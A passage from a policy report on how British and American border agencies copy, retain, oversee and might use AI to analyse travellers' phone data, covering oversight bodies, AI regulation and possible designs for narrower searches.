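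Police follow stricter rules for fingerprints and DNA taken during the same examination than for copied phone data. If the traveller has no convictions, police can keep fingerprints and DNA for more than five years only by making a formal national security determination, which the Biometrics Commissioner oversees. No commissioner oversees how long police keep phone data, although Hall notes that it could plausibly be called far more revealing. The Biometrics Commissioner resigned in August 2024, and the government didn't fill the post until July 2025.

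A traveller can ask the police force for a copy of the data it holds about them, or ask it to delete the data. The force can refuse if complying would harm national security, and it may decline even to confirm that it holds anything. The traveller can then complain to the Information Commissioner or go to court. Hall has recommended that the government and police explain how retention, review and deletion work in practice when the data is spread over many systems. Without that explanation, a traveller can't easily tell whether other copies remain after a force deletes its own.

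### Where American agencies keep the data

CBP officers upload data from searched devices to the Automated Targeting System (ATS), which CBP uses to assess travellers and cargo. DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment Update for the Automated Targeting System* lists other information the system takes in, including visa records and the government's terrorist watchlist. An officer can therefore compare a phone's contents with much other information about its owner.

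In 2022, Senator Ron Wyden disclosed that about 2,700 officials could search the phone data in this system, and that CBP kept it for 15 years. That matches the general limit in the department's 2012 public notice for ATS, but the notice also lets records linked to an investigation or a law enforcement alert stay accessible for as long as that matter lasts, even beyond 15 years. CBP's directive also tells officers to destroy copies that they have no grounds to keep, so not all copied data is held for 15 years.

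The Border Patrol has a separate system, PLX, which is Pen-Link software that CBP paid for again in September 2025. According to a privacy assessment covered in Nextgov's *CBP Shifts to Enterprise Approach to Manage Phone Searches at U.S. Borders* (2020), more agents might see personal information from searched devices, even if it was unrelated to their cases. Any central store of data carries this risk, and an AI tool that searches the whole store would increase it.

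CBP can also share the data it keeps. Its 2018 directive added no limits beyond those in other laws and policies on sharing retained copies with federal, state, local and foreign police. An agency that receives a copy applies its own retention rules, so it may still hold data that CBP has deleted.

The public description of these searches is out of date. DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment Update for Border Searches of Electronic Devices* (2018) explains the risks of searches under the 2018 directive, which CBP replaced in January 2026. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS issues Privacy Impact Assessment update on searches of electronic devices* still lists the assessment as fully in effect. A new assessment could also cover LLM translation, which the newer directive appears to allow without suspicion.

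Getting data deleted is difficult. The Privacy Act gives American citizens and permanent residents some rights to see and correct federal records, but DHS has exempted much of ATS from them. Any traveller can use the department's redress programme, DHS TRIP, which is mainly for people whom officers repeatedly delay or refuse to let board. It can correct a mistaken identity but doesn't guarantee that a phone's copied contents will be erased. A lawsuit sometimes works better, though few travellers will sue, because they may not know that their data was copied. Rejhane Lazoja, an American whose iPhone officers took at Newark airport in 2018, asked a court to order the return of her data, and the government agreed in a settlement to delete it.

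### What each overseer can see and compel

Six bodies could in principle examine phone searches or the tools behind them. Their powers differ a great deal:

| Body | What it can see | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Reviewer (UK) | Secret material, and the police and officials who use the powers | Nothing; the role relies on cooperation and publicity |
| Information Commissioner (UK) | How police handle personal data, subject to national security exemptions | Information, access for an audit, and changes to unlawful practices |
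| Forensic Science Regulator (England and Wales) | The methods that forensic units use in criminal cases | A halt to forensic work that creates a serious risk to justice |
| DHS Inspector General (US) | Nearly all of the department's records | Documents, but not changes in practice |
| DHS Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties (US) | Complaints and the records relevant to them | No change in practice; it makes recommendations |
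| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (US) | Federal counter-terrorism programmes, including classified ones | Documents from federal agencies, but not changes in practice |

The Independent Reviewer has the best access to Schedule 7 but cannot issue orders. The Information Commissioner can, but exemptions limit that power in the cases that matter most here.

### What the Independent Reviewer found

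Hall's main finding about phones is that the government publishes no figures on how many of them police download or seize. He has recommended that police start collecting these figures, along with figures on access to online accounts once that power is in use, with the aim of publishing them. The figures would show whether police copy nearly every phone they examine or only a minority. They wouldn't show how police analyse the copies, which would require a separate count of searches that used AI.

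Hall also asked counter-terrorism police to analyse complaints about stops at ports. There were fewer than 20 registered complaints in each of 2022 and 2024, and fewer than 10 in each of 2023 and 2025. The most common complaints were about being targeted for reasons such as nationality or religion, and about being detained without grounds. The figures are too inconsistent between forces for official publication, and they exclude complaints that forces resolved locally. They are also a poor guide to problems with data, because travellers who never learn that software misread a message cannot complain about it.

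Campaign groups often tell Hall that police examine some people repeatedly. He recommended considering whether police could publish how many people they examine more than once a year. A mistaken AI flag that stays in a police database could also lead to another stop, and police might then treat the second stop as support for the first.

The government has moved slowly on these points. When the Home Office's *Report of the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation* (2026) announced Hall's report on 29 April, the Home Secretary promised a formal response "in due course", but none is known to have followed. In the previous round, the Home Office published *The Government Response to the Annual Report* (2025), in which the Home Secretary accepted his advice to consider how Schedule 7 should work now that phones hold so much data, so that seizing them doesn't become routine. She wrote that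 officials were already considering extra safeguards. By then, the government had also asked Parliament to let police keep phones for longer. The response's section on AI covers terrorists' use of the technology, not the police's.

Delay weakens this kind of oversight even when the government agrees. Hall's report on 2024 came out 16 months after the year ended. If police had introduced an AI tool in January 2024 and he had found a serious fault in it, the public might not have learned of it for more than two years.

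Hall planned to devote his last annual report to digital matters in terrorism and counter-terrorism. It doesn't appear to have come out before he left in November 2026, which fits his usual schedule of giving the Home Secretary a draft to check that month. Rupert Jones, a former judge, took over on 23 November, according to the Home Office's *Reviewer of state threats and terrorism legislation appointed* (2026). Jones has sat on the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about covert surveillance, so he knows how agencies handle secret data. Like Hall, he will review both terrorism and hostile-state powers. The role gives him access to secret information and the people who hold it, according to the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's website. He could ask police whether they run AI on Schedule 7 downloads, which public documents don't show.

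### The British regulators

The Information Commissioner enforces data protection law (a 2025 Act provides for a new Information Commission to take over the role). The office has investigated police phone extraction away from the border. Privacy International's *New policing bill fails to provide sufficient safeguards around extraction* cites the office's finding of numerous security risks in how police collected and stored data from victims' and witnesses' phones. The office isn't known to have published a similar investigation of ports. It could still ask, for example, whether police assessed the risks of an AI tool before using it there and whether a vendor keeps any of the data. But police can claim an exemption from much of data protection law where national security requires it, and a minister can certify that the exemption applies.

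The Forensic Science Regulator comes closest to an official check on accuracy. The regulator's statutory code, in force since October 2023, covers much of the digital forensic work for criminal cases in England and Wales. It requires forensic units to show that a method works for its intended purpose before relying on it. For an LLM, this should mean testing the model on the kind of messages it will read, because a good score on English chats about drugs would be weak evidence that it can read Kurdish family chats accurately.

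The code is aimed at criminal justice, however, and most port examinations never lead to a prosecution. It is less clear whether the code applies when an officer uses a summary only to decide which questions to ask next, or when an immigration official is deciding whether to let someone in. Forces therefore have an incentive to use a tool only for leads, which could spare them the cost of testing it, even though a bad lead can make a traveller miss a flight or spend hours in detention.

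### What the American auditors found

The DHS Inspector General has published two known audits of travellers' device searches. In the first, in 2018, auditors found problems in 130 of the 194 search reports they read (67%), according to Techdirt's *CBP's Border Device Search Program Is An Undersupervised Catastrophe*. Many of these were paperwork failures, so the figure doesn't mean that two-thirds of the searches were unlawful, though nobody can tell which searches were unlawful without reliable paperwork.

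Officers were supposed to delete travellers' information from portable drives after uploading it to ATS, but auditors found it still on drives at three of the five ports they examined. Nextgov's *CBP Officers Aren’t Deleting Data After Warrantless Device Searches, IG Says* (2018) reports that CBP covered this step in training but had no written policy on it. Auditors also checked 40 reports written after an April 2017 memo required officers to take phones offline, and 14 did not show that a supervisor had confirmed the disconnection. CBP has since added a compulsory field for this confirmation to the reports, but a completed field does not prove that the check took place.

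The second audit, in 2021, found that CBP was still failing to document and conduct searches properly, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's published summary. Both audits came out years before CBP said it wanted AI to analyse extracted data, so they didn't assess how well it supervises such tools. But they suggest that CBP would struggle to reconstruct an AI search afterwards, because it had trouble recording even whether a phone was in airplane mode. To review an AI search, an auditor would need to know what the officer asked, which version of the model produced the answer and which messages it used.

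A later audit looked at the phones that CBP gives its own staff, who carry more than 70,000 of them. The agency didn't reliably wipe lost and retired equipment, according to Biometric Update's *CBP fails to protect data on tens of thousands of mobile devices*. The audit doesn't show that any traveller's data leaked, but the result is discouraging because CBP asks travellers to trust it to delete copies of their data.

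The other two American bodies are in a weaker position. In March 2025, DHS announced cuts that removed nearly all the staff of its Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties, which investigates complaints about issues such as religious profiling. After advocacy groups sued, the department said the office would continue the work the law requires. It is unclear how much the office can investigate with a much smaller staff.

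The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board lost its quorum in January 2025, when President Trump removed its three Democratic members. The board can't approve new investigations without a quorum, and it isn't clear whether it has since regained one. Even a full board could oversee only some CBP searches, because its remit is counter-terrorism and many of the searches concern customs or immigration.

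### American rules on high-impact AI

The White House budget office set the main federal rules in an April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21. They apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Before using such a tool, an agency must test it under conditions close to real use and assess its likely effects. Once the tool is in use, the agency must monitor it, train its users, keep a human in charge of important decisions and, where appropriate, give affected people a way to appeal.

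Agencies had until April 2026 to comply with the rules or stop using the tool. If CBP or ICE followed the rules, they would have measured how often a phone-triage tool flags harmless messages before letting officers rely on it. But the agency runs or arranges the test and doesn't have to publish the error rates. Senior officials can waive individual requirements, and the rules don't cover national security systems.

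The biggest gap is in the definition, which DHS has already used to exclude 46 of its AI uses. An agency could exclude phone triage by arguing that an officer reads each flagged message before deciding, but that officer may never see the other messages that would have explained the flagged one.

DHS published its latest inventory of AI uses before the compliance deadline, so the next one should include more information about testing. Any entry for phone data will be worth checking to see whether it describes a test on real phones or only repeats the vendor's account.

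### What the EU's AI Act would require

The EU's AI Act regulates AI according to its use. It classes tools as high-risk if border authorities use them to assess the security or migration risk a traveller poses, or if officials use them to help decide asylum or visa applications. The same applies to tools that police use to assess the reliability of evidence or to profile people during investigations.

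An LLM that read a phone's contents and rated its owner as a security risk would almost certainly count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. The German asylum office's software, if it counts as AI at all, is a strong candidate too, because it gives officials evidence for or against an applicant's account of where they come from. A program that only translated messages might be exempt, since the Act exempts narrow or preparatory tasks. The exemption doesn't apply to tools that profile people, so an LLM that translated a chat and added a remark about the sender's loyalties would be hard to exempt.

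The maker of a high-risk tool must document its accuracy, design it so that people can oversee it, and build in automatic logging. For most police and migration tools, the maker checks its own compliance, and no outside laboratory has to repeat the tests. The agency using the tool must assess its effect on people's rights before first use, assign trained staff to supervise it, and keep its logs. The agency must also register the tool in a non-public part of the EU database. National data protection authorities or similar bodies supervise these uses and can demand the documents, which the Independent Reviewer can't do.

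None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026 in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". Tools already in use may have longer, because the original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make existing systems comply. The Act also exempts AI used solely for national security.

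The Act doesn't bind British or American agencies at home, but it could help them indirectly. If MSAB, which is based in Sweden, has to measure the accuracy of a high-risk product for its European customers, a British force could ask for the same results before buying.

### Who tests a tool before officers use it?

No independent body is known to have tested an AI tool on phones like those travellers carry, in either Britain or the United States. NIST tests whether forensic tools copy and decode data correctly, but not whether an AI model interprets messages correctly, for example by recognising a joke. Vendors test their own products but publish little about errors. CBP and the British police may have run private trials of AI phone analysis, but they haven't published any results.

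An outside laboratory could test the tool on phones with known contents, so it wouldn't need any traveller's data. It would have to repeat the test after major updates, because a vendor can replace the model inside a product without renaming the product. The Forensic Science Regulator's code and the American memorandum both provide a basis for demanding such a test, if they apply to the tool.

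## Could automated analysis make phone searches narrower?

Although automation can let officers learn more from a phone, it could also reduce how much of the phone's contents they see. An officer searching by hand for bomb-making instructions has to look at family photographs to rule them out. Software could check everything and show the officer only the items that answer a defined question. On most phones it would show nothing, so the traveller would keep more privacy than in a search by hand.

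Innocent travellers might also leave sooner. Hall says police may examine a phone while its owner waits, then end the examination because the contents have dispelled their suspicions. About 60% of the UK's Schedule 7 examinations in 2024 lasted an hour or more. If software could help dispel those suspicions within the first hour, police wouldn't have to detain the traveller and so couldn't take fingerprints or DNA. However, part of the delay comes from copying the phone, which faster analysis doesn't shorten, and copying less would save the most time.

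Automated analysis can narrow a phone search only if the search is for something software can identify, such as a known child abuse image. It is much harder to build a filter for whether a person appears to be involved in terrorism, because almost anything on the phone might be relevant.

### Copying only part of the phone

In a selective extraction, the examiner copies only certain apps, file types or dates, such as the photographs from March. Commercial tools commonly offer these options, and British policy favours them in criminal cases. The Home Office tells its immigration crime investigators to focus extractions on the evidence they expect to find, the period of the offence, and the relevant communications, search terms, files and apps. According to its guidance, law enforcement no longer routinely extracts everything, "as this is rarely proportionate and necessary". The Home Office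 also tells investigators to consider viewing or capturing the material on the phone itself.

Hall was told, however, that police at ports must download an increasing number of devices in full before they can examine them meaningfully. He gives no figures. A plausible reason is that shallow extraction misses some data. According to *MoLIFE* (2026), a paper on methods for examining phones, methods that leave the phone's protections in place can't reach deep system data. An examiner who needs that data may have to copy all the files and select from them afterwards.

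The two accounts can both be true, because an investigator may "focus" on one month of messages by copying only those, or by copying the whole phone and opening only those. The second method limits what people read but not what the agency holds. The Home Office has removed its detailed instructions on extraction and review from the public version of the guidance, so outsiders can't tell which method its investigators normally use.

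A narrow selection can also leave out context. The Home Office accepts in its rules for victims' and witnesses' phones that investigators may need the messages immediately before and after a relevant comment. A more basic problem for border searches is that an officer who suspects nothing in particular has no basis for choosing one date range over another, whereas a criminal investigator usually has an offence, with a date and some names.

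### Matching without keeping a copy

The British border scan for child abuse images is the clearest working example of a narrow search, because it gives the officer only an alert. It also leaves no copy of the phone's data, so nobody can search that copy later for something else.

The scan's main weakness is that it finds only images already in the database. The government acknowledges in its Crime and Policing Act 2026 factsheet that the scan would miss new images that police haven't yet catalogued, so a man who photographs his own victims could pass the scan.

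Automated scans can also miss pictures that messaging apps have altered. Salivio (2026), in *Cyacomb tool spots altered child abuse images faster*, reported that a new Cyacomb feature can identify such pictures on a phone in minutes. That is slower than the border scan, and looser matching generally produces more false matches.

Speed may also come at the expense of thoroughness. In Forensic Focus' *Cyacomb Examiner Product Demonstration*, the operator chooses a list of fingerprints and a "scan confidence", such as 99%. Suppose a scan gets its speed by checking a random share *q* of the files. If the phone holds *n* illegal images, the chance of finding at least one is:

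1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

Checking 4.5% of the files would find a collection of 100 images 99% of the time, but a single image only 4.5% of the time. Such a scan would therefore catch most collectors, but someone whose phone passed could still have a few images on it. It is unclear whether Cyacomb's setting works this way, or whether Border Force uses the company's products.

The list needs checking too, as the police list in Urumqi showed. The Internet Watch Foundation now offers police a filter covering 2.2 million child abuse images. Police can use it to match files on a suspect's device but can't recreate the pictures from it. This protects the children in them, but it also means police can't check the list by inspecting the filter, so someone independent would have to examine the original images.

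### Opening the phone in stages

Under staged access, an officer might start with the contacts or photographs and need a good reason to open anything else. Hall discusses this when comparing two safeguards. The first is a higher threshold, such as requiring reasonable suspicion that a phone contains terrorism-related information before police may keep it for the longer period. He sees a drawback when the suspicion rests on highly sensitive intelligence. The second is extra approval from an inspector, a superintendent or a judicial officer. He thinks extra approval might be strongly preferable if police could examine phones in steps, but the need for full downloads prevents this.

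Having to copy the whole phone may be less of an obstacle to narrow searches than it sounds, because police can copy data without reading it. They could put the copy in an encrypted store that opens one category of data at a time, with separate approval for each. The full copy would still exist and police would control the keys, so this would protect travellers much better against a curious officer than against a change in policy.

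British law already has partial versions of staged access. When police use the 2025 power over irregular arrivals' phones, they need an inspector's approval at each step, though the Home Office confirms that immigration officers don't need it. Section 178 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 is a weaker version, because a single approval can cover several online accounts and everything in them.

Searching a phone in stages also does little to narrow the search if supervisors never refuse to approve the next stage. As the six-hour limit approaches, a supervisor may have only an AI summary of the first stage to rely on, and a false alarm in that summary could become the reason for searching the rest of the phone. Publishing how often supervisors refuse would help outsiders judge whether the approvals actually limit searches.

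### Keeping lawyers' and journalists' messages apart

A privilege filter looks for confidential legal or journalistic material and sets it aside before the examining officer can see it. It might search for lawyers' names, law firms' email addresses and phrases such as "legal advice", or use a model to judge each conversation. Software for reviewing documents in lawsuits already does this. The published British and American border procedures rely on people to do it, and it is unclear whether any agency has automated the process.

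An automated filter has to read the material it protects, which is an obvious objection to using one. The Home Office's rules for criminal investigations raise the same problem. Investigators must not search for legally privileged material, but if they reasonably believe a phone could hold some, they can use "seize and sift" powers to take the phone away and separate the material later, which requires a person or program to look at it. A program that passes none of the material on is a smaller threat to the client than a police officer, or even an independent lawyer, who may remember what they read.

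A filter for privileged messages would have to run before any other analysis. Once forensic software has indexed the phone or calculated embeddings, the index or embeddings include those messages too, and moving the originals to a sealed folder doesn't remove them from there.

An automated filter for protected material would also make mistakes. If a solicitor's phone holds 5,000 client messages, a filter that catches 98% of them misses 100. Clients rarely write "privileged" on a WhatsApp message, and many people save their lawyer under a first name. A traveller can help by naming their lawyer, but a journalist can't safely name a source, because the source's name or number may itself need protecting. The list of withheld items can also reveal sensitive information, such as that someone messaged a criminal defence firm 40 times in the week after a bombing.

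### Logging every query and deleting the copy

A log would record each query put to the software, who made it, when, and what the software returned. This could show whether an officer looking for smugglers had also asked about the traveller's religion. In criminal investigations with large amounts of data, the Home Office already expects investigators to record their search strategy and the reasons for it, the techniques and software they used, who ran the search, and the date and time.

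Another of its rules is harder to apply to an LLM. A second practitioner should be able to use the audit trail to repeat the process and get the same results, but an LLM can give different answers to the same question. The log therefore has to keep the answers and the messages they were based on, which makes it another sensitive record of the traveller's life. Someone also has to read the log. In a prosecution, the defence has good reason to study it, but after an examination that leads to no further action, probably nobody will unless an auditor is assigned to sample such logs.

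Software that erases its copy of a phone's data when it finds nothing is simple to design. The Home Office requires a slower deletion process in criminal cases, where investigators must promptly mark all copies for deletion once they have no lawful basis to keep them, for example after a case ends with no further action.

In terrorism cases, police can object to deleting the copy of a phone after a negative result, because a contact who seems unimportant today may turn out next year to have been planning an attack. This is a serious argument, but it applies equally to every phone in the country, so it can't by itself justify keeping copies of phones whose owners police have just cleared.

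Deleting the copy of a phone's data also limits what an auditor can learn from the logs. The auditor can see that the software reported nothing but can't find out what it missed. Testing the software on phones with known contents avoids most of this problem.

### Is a search by a machine an intrusion?

The case for these designs assumes that a traveller loses little or no privacy if only a machine examines the phone. The US Supreme Court used similar reasoning in *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005) when it held that a drug dog's sniff around a lawfully stopped car wasn't a search under the Fourth Amendment, because the sniff could reveal only illegal drugs, in which nobody has a legitimate privacy interest. Justice Souter objected in dissent that dogs make mistakes. Exact matching against known child abuse images is a close parallel, but an LLM that reads all the messages isn't, because it processes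 lawful secrets and could report any of them.

In 2018, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court took the stricter view that automated number-plate checks interfered with the rights of every driver checked, including those whose plates produced no match. The police cameras in the case compared passing cars' plates with a wanted list and immediately deleted those that didn't match. The decision departed from the court's own 2008 ruling. Such checks could still be lawful, but the state had to justify them.

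The German approach suits phones better because the traveller has to unlock the phone and hand it over, risks a false match, and cannot confirm that the machine did only what the officer said. Scans can still be allowed if they are treated as intrusions, but even a small intrusion needs a justification, and scanning more people requires a stronger one.

### Cheaper searches could become more common

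The number of phones searched could rise quickly. Hall regards the limited number of officers as the main protection against overuse of Schedule 7, and a fast scan weakens that protection. If handling each phone takes two minutes on top of the 15-second scan, one officer could check about 210 phones in an eight-hour shift. A dozen officers could scan more phones in a day than the number of people police examined under Schedule 7 at ports in Great Britain in all of 2024. The child abuse scan can't be used this way because officers need suspicion to run it, but Schedule 7 has no such requirement.

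A narrow scan can also lead to a broad search if the person refuses it. About 20% of people refused during the consent trials at the British border. Since the Crime and Policing Act 2026 received Royal Assent on 29 April, refusing can lead to a full forensic download, which may uncover other offences, according to the government's factsheet. Some people who refuse will be hiding abuse images, but others may have client files or intimate photographs on their phones, and they also risk a full download.

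Agencies also have reasons to widen a narrow tool, since evidence of other crimes is useful to them. Immigration officers who use the 2025 power must notify the relevant investigators, usually the police, if they reasonably believe that a phone holds evidence of a non-immigration offence. Software that showed officers only messages about smuggling would hide most of that evidence. Hiding it would protect travellers but also prevent some convictions, and an agency could undo the protection by adding another category to the settings.

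### Technical limits and legal limits

Requiring suspicion before a search reduces the number of people searched and makes a flag more likely to be right, provided the suspicion concerns the same material as the flag. It also helps define what to search for, because an officer who has to explain the suspicion will usually have to mention a person, event or period, and software can filter by those. But once the officer has met the requirement, it doesn't limit how much of the phone a model reads.

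Warrants can also narrow searches, because in the United States they must describe what officers may search for. Requiring them for forensic searches alone looks manageable, despite the usual objection that borders are too busy. CBP's 4,396 forensic searches in 2025 would have meant about 12 applications a day across the whole country, compared with about 150 a day for all 55,318 of its device searches. Officers would need an exception for emergencies, and some would probably search by hand instead.

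A ban on certain inferences limits what the software can report. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned using biometric data such as faces to infer a person's religion, politics or sexual orientation, with an exception for some police work. That ban doesn't cover inferring these things from messages. A wider ban would be worth having, but an officer could still learn that someone is gay by reading an accurate translation of their messages, even if the model inferred nothing. A wider ban would also be almost impossible to enforce without query logs.

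Legal limits are harder to remove than software settings, which an agency may be able to change quickly. Technical limits are easier to check, since an outsider can test whether a tool shows only matches but can't test whether an officer's suspicion was genuine. The two work best together when the law prescribes the technical limit. Section 84 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 does this only in part. It confines the scan to child abuse images but lets officers use any technology the Secretary of State approves for finding them. Ministers could later approve a classifier for images not previously identified as abuse, which could wrongly flag parents' photographs of their own children on a beach. The section doesn't require ministers to publish the classifier's error rate before approving it.
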